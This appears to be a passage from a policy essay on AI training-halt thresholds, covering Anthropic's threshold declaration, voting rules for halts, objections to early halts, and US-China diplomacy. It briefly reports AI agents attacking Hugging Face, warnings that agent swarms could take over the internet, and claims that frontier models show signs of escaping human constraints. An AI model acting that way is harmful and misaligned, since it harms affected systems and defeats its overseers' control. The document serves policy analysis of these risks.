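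The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy explicitly allows a decision based on expectation. This is sensible because by the time a faster trend appears in benchmark scores, the research behind the tested models is months old. Anthropic did what supporters of early thresholds recommend by declaring the limit met before the evidence from its current models was beyond doubt.

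Outsiders can check a measurement much more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR could not publish the company's forecasts either. Even the measurements left room for disagreement. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. If a halt had depended on this threshold, a difference of 0.03 could have decided whether it happened.

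### What the threshold led to

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. The plan for meeting the threshold consists mainly of ambitious security research, detailed logging of the company's AI development, closer study of its models' behaviour and more outside review. Some of this work was already done. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed a planned system for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early.

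Twenty days after the determination, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described stopping or pausing AI development in general as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but he wanted the field to slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens already moved.

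The evidence that the threshold caused the delay is weak. Amodei called the decision proactive, and neither Nolan nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports any connection with the threshold. The threshold and the delay may share a cause, since a company that expects very fast progress has reason to improve its security. The delay was also partial. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

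Anthropic will also voluntarily wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also wants government agencies to be able to block the training of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, which is close to a conditional halt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

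Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the six-week delay. This is weak evidence against the idea that a listed company can never afford to stop, because it reflects only one morning's trading and a six-week delay is very different from an indefinite halt.

Anthropic declared that this threshold had been reached about nine months after removing the pause that might have followed. It had earlier worried that it would be tempted to stay silent if a declaration had demanding consequences. Honest declarations are probably easier to get when the consequences are less demanding. In a treaty, opponents could similarly leave the halt threshold unchanged but negotiate away the obligation to halt. Any safeguard against moving the threshold would therefore have to protect that obligation too.

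### Making a line harder to move

The simplest safeguard is to make the halt the default, so that it continues unless a large majority votes to lift it. The 1899 balloon ban expired unless governments renewed it, so those that had come to like aircraft only had to let it lapse. The British embryo limit, by contrast, stays in force until Parliament changes it.

Repeated votes on whether to lift a halt favour its opponents, who have to win only once. Requiring a large majority reduces this advantage. Suppose, for example, that nine governments vote every year and that, while the evidence is unclear, each is equally likely to vote either way. If five votes are enough to lift the halt, the chance of lifting it is 50% in any one year and 97% within five years. If seven votes are needed, these chances fall to 9% and 38%.

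The same rule also makes mistaken halts harder to lift. If the evidence comes to favour lifting the halt, and each government has an 80% chance of voting to end it, the halt would survive the next vote only 2% of the time when five votes are needed to end it, but 26% of the time when seven are needed. Since early alarms are mostly false, this is a serious drawback, though a mistaken halt becomes less likely to survive with each further vote.

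Real governments don't vote independently, and only a few of them matter for frontier training. If the United States and China were the only countries able to break the halt, a seven-to-two vote would mean little with those two in the minority. A rule requiring both their votes to lift the halt would assure each that the other couldn't end it by recruiting allies, but it couldn't stop either from leaving.

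Another weakness is that the party deciding whether a limit has been reached is often the one the limit would restrain. Outside judges address this, and Anthropic has taken some steps towards using them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model past the automated research threshold and redacts important information.

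These reviewers can criticise Anthropic's decisions but can't overrule them. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to protect the company's public mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule that trust. If states agreed to a halt, judges would need the power to declare for themselves that the threshold had been reached, and access to evidence that neither side could redact. Governments would find that hard to accept, but without it the judges could only publish a conclusion without most of the evidence for it, as METR did.

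Preset review dates give people who want a change a legitimate time to ask for it, which makes it easier to refuse them between reviews. They work best when the treaty also lists the evidence that the review will consider, and when the limit stays in force if the review reaches no conclusion. Otherwise the limit effectively expires on the review date, with the last-minute racing that Forethought expects. California's law requires a yearly review but doesn't specify which findings would justify raising or lowering the number.

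A yearly review may also be too slow for a compute threshold. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, the limit would have to fall by about 44% every quarter to keep the permitted capability constant. The quarterly cut would be about 24% at a threefold yearly rate and about 64% at a sixtyfold rate. A treaty could schedule these cuts in advance, using an agreed estimate and correcting it at each review. Keeping the permitted capability constant would then not require winning a new vote, and those who wanted a looser limit would have to argue for slowing the cuts.

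A power to lower the limit is therefore as important as a barrier to raising it. The naval treaty's escalator clause allowed only increases. MIRI's draft allows emergency changes, and the European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. The most protective arrangement would let a small technical body lower the limit quickly and require a large majority to raise it. But a government might refuse to sign if it feared that its rivals could use that body to shut down its best projects. One compromise would be to let emergency cuts lapse unless a wider vote confirmed them. The limit would then go back up by default, even when the cut was a response to a new danger.

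None of these safeguards binds a state that withdraws. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, and Japan gave it in December 1934, so the other powers knew two years ahead that Japan would be free of the treaty's limits in 1937. An AI treaty could require the same and keep inspectors in place during the notice period. That period would have to be at least as long as other governments needed to respond, which the breakout proposal puts at about a year. A government in a hurry might not wait, but training a larger model before the notice ran out would be an open and unambiguous violation.

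## Charges that an early halt is premature

Many opponents of a halt on AI training say it is too soon, but they mean different things. Some think today's models are too weak to teach researchers anything useful, or that serious harm is a long way off. These objections could fade as AI improves. Others expect a halt to protect the leading companies, hold back a rival country or delay valuable inventions. Waiting wouldn't answer those objections, and an early threshold could strengthen some of them.

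### Time that nobody could use

In March 2023, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so he compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered the leading models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

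This argument implies a minimum useful threshold. A halt gives researchers time to study models at the level where development stopped, but they won't learn much about dangerous behaviour that appears only in stronger models. On Amodei's account, however, the leading models have passed that minimum, so the argument no longer counts against a halt at the present frontier. It may not count against a lower threshold either, provided the treaty lets people keep their existing models, as MIRI's draft does. It is a better objection to the breakout proposal, which would require deleting the models that researchers most need to study.

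Even in 2023, governments could have used a pause to trace chips, train inspectors and negotiate with each other. That work would take years, and none of it requires a capable model. Amodei himself mentions public deliberation as one benefit of slowing down. But few governments took the danger seriously in 2023, so they might have done none of this.

The argument that a halt is premature also needs a test for when it stops applying, such as models deceiving their developers without being told to. Otherwise a developer could make the argument at every capability level, and in 2029 someone could also dismiss the models of 2026 as too primitive.

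Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He doesn't conclude that training should stop, but he added in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Harms that arrive slowly

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, suggested in September that people were exaggerating the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

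In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out the underlying view and puts AI in the same category as electricity and the internet.

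They also question how close AI is to automating AI research. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where models have improved rapidly, and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier models wrote. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast doesn't contradict this, because it concerned well-specified tasks.

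If Kapoor and colleagues are right, an army would have to reorganise before a better model helped it much, so the zone of strategic advantage may begin at a higher capability level than governments suppose. Negotiators would then have more room to set a threshold below the zone. But states decide whether to stop based on the advantage they expect, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A president who believes that will be reluctant to stop near the frontier even if the advantage is decades away.

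The argument's main weakness is that institutions slow down only the uses of AI that depend on them. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone's approval. Amodei feared in September 2026 that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period starts in March 2027, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

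Kapoor and colleagues would rely more on making society resilient to such attacks, which they consider the most neglected defence. They still accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their position is therefore a better argument against an indefinite halt than against a temporary one that governments use to strengthen their defences.

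### Rules that suit the companies already ahead

Sacks described Amodei's November proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often by keeping competitors out. The proposals include outside audits, evaluators inside companies and a wait before a new model can help build the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that these are fixed costs, which big laboratories can absorb and makers of small custom models can't. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a startup that takes in $10 million.

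In October, Sacks had objected to the low compute threshold in a draft bill circulating in Congress. The bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His prediction is plausible because, at MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly $10 million, which a well-funded startup can raise.

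VandeHei and Allen answer that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. That is a reason to regulate small models, but it doesn't lower the cost of compliance for the companies that build them.

A halt also differs from an audit in that it does the most damage to the companies about to cross the threshold, usually the largest, while an audit costs small companies proportionally more. Those large companies have not asked for an early halt. On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This resembles a conditional halt, but they were discussing superintelligence, so the threshold would probably be well above the level at which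 AI gives a strategic advantage.

The charge is more convincing against a threshold below today's leading models. If companies could keep the models they had already trained, OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling theirs, and no newcomer could legally train a competitor during the halt. A threshold above the frontier would at least let others catch up. With the lower threshold, governments could require the leaders to license their models at a controlled price or to delete them, but licensing would leave the same few companies in charge of the technology, and they would fight deletion hard.

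Sacks also replied to Amodei that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission. "Go ahead, you guys are the frontier," he wrote in September (quoted in Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Anthropic later delayed a training run on its own. But one company's delay doesn't bind its competitors, and Amodei argues that only a law can make all of them comply.

### A rival's fear of being held back

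Amodei's September essay gave China a reason to suspect any American proposal to slow down. He proposed a slowdown but also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also wrote that he expected his measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, and Global Times quoted that passage in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

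Two days after the essay appeared, China's foreign ministry responded that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the paper that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation on the pace of AI while trying to slow China down.

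Three days before Amodei published his essay, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry was answering American allegations about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, though some coverage presented the statement as a reply to Amodei. The timing suggests that Beijing already saw American restrictions on AI as an attempt to hold China back before the essay appeared.

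If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to the best chips, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in comments to ABC News, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The United States could ease its export controls in return for inspections. But in November Amodei still wanted it to keep the controls while it sought coordination with China, and any American government would find it hard to give up such an advantage before it trusted the inspectors.

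These Chinese statements object to a slowdown that comes with chip controls, and none of them rejects a halt that binds both countries equally. A common threshold could also help the country that is behind, depending on where the threshold is. Finke assumes that American models are seven months ahead. If so, and both countries halted at the present American frontier, Chinese developers could catch up in about seven months at the current pace. If both halted below their best models and kept what they had, the gap would stay the same.

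On this point, the United States has a reason to prefer the lower threshold and China the higher one. This is encouraging for an early halt in one respect, since the leading country is usually the hardest to persuade. But China would probably want something in exchange for accepting permanent second place, particularly if the United States also kept more chips and could move further ahead whenever the halt ended.

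### Inventions that come late

Amodei's own account of AI's benefits is a strong argument against delay. In the September essay, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Delayed cures may come too late to help people who are ill now.

How much medicine a halt would delay depends partly on the bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues describe. Suppose that AI finds 100 promising drugs a year but hospitals and regulators can start trials of only 40. After two years the backlog would be 120 drugs, enough for three years of trials. A one-year halt would then delay no trials, although better models might have found better drugs than those in the backlog. If there is no backlog and progress depends on better models, a one-year halt could delay cures by up to a year.

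A treaty that left existing models in use would delay only improvements on them. A lower threshold would block more of those improvements, so the objection that a halt is premature gets stronger as the threshold falls.

As another example of harmful caution, Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers. That resistance keeps people from using a technology that already works, whereas a halt on frontier training would probably leave such cars on the road. The two policies therefore have different downsides, though people who resent years of excessive caution about useful products may still oppose a halt.

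The benefits lost by halting early could outweigh a small risk of moderate harm, but they wouldn't by themselves justify continuing if doing so carried a serious chance of catastrophe.

### What experts wanted from a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports what experts think a good threshold should look like, but not how early they think it should be set. Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and elsewhere invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 outside researchers. The 166 who took part came from universities, governments, companies and civil society in fairly similar proportions. Of those who gave a location, 31% lived in the United States, 16% in Britain and 14% in France.

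Survey respondents rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). In the table, a red line is a capability that would be unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer had.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
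| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Companies should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses | 0.50 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

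The participants agreed most about procedure. They wanted thresholds to be justified, enforceable by governments, adjusted for uncertainty and "future-proof", which in the survey meant frequently updated. They strongly opposed leaving the decision to AI companies, and many worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold. These concerns are a reason to take the charge of regulatory capture seriously, though the participants' preferred remedy was to involve more people in setting thresholds.

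Survey respondents were less supportive of stopping when the danger was less obvious. Pausing at a red line scored 1.27, compared with 0.83 for pausing at a capability threshold when safeguards were inadequate. A more general statement, that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development, produced the second-widest disagreement in the survey, and more than a fifth of responses to it were neutral. The statements were worded differently, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that even people who favour thresholds would be less willing to halt at an early one, where the danger is hardest to see.

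Private-sector participants slightly opposed using compute thresholds to choose models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79). This is weak evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wants compute thresholds for its own protection, although the private sector includes many companies that compete with the leaders.

Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds were appropriate, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were appropriate. Respondents also answered before the acceleration that METR measured and the break-in at Hugging Face, so their answers may understate how willing they would be to support a halt now.

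### What governments have accepted

At their summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. They also planned to improve crisis communications between their militaries. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the smaller steps could stop problems from escalating. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

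In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents then reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement is a halt, and developers remain free to train whatever they like. Both governments could accept the agreements without giving up a capability they wanted. The channel might still help a later halt, because inspectors who found a suspicious training run would need a quick way to raise it with the other government.

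American politicians have mostly opposed going further. The day after Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium and warned about China, according to Saunders. The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. VandeHei and Allen found that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the essay.

Some people close to the technology and to the Chinese leadership have been more alarmed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories know the work and many presumably benefit financially from it, so their concern carries some weight. But they asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to agree on than a date or threshold. Their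 request also partly avoids the charge of prematurity, because governments could build the tools now and decide later whether to use them.

In November an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but it shows that this fear is acceptable in official circles in Beijing, which matters because a halt needs some fear on both sides.

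All these statements describe what people think in 2026, or what they want others to believe they think. A halt would depend on what governments think when a model crosses the threshold, and by then their fear and the advantage they expect may both have changed. Amodei's view of slowing down changed between 2023 and 2026 because the models changed. A serious incident could make the US government more cautious just as quickly, or a breakthrough could make a government reluctant to stop even if it had long supported a halt.

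Statements are also weak evidence of a government's intentions, because making them requires no sacrifice. Governments may promise restraint mainly to encourage others, as many of Barrett and Dannenberg's players did, or sound unwilling because they hope for a better offer. Trump's remark about winning may be a sincere refusal or an opening position. A government would give better evidence by making a concession, for example by admitting foreign inspectors to one of its data centres before any treaty required it.
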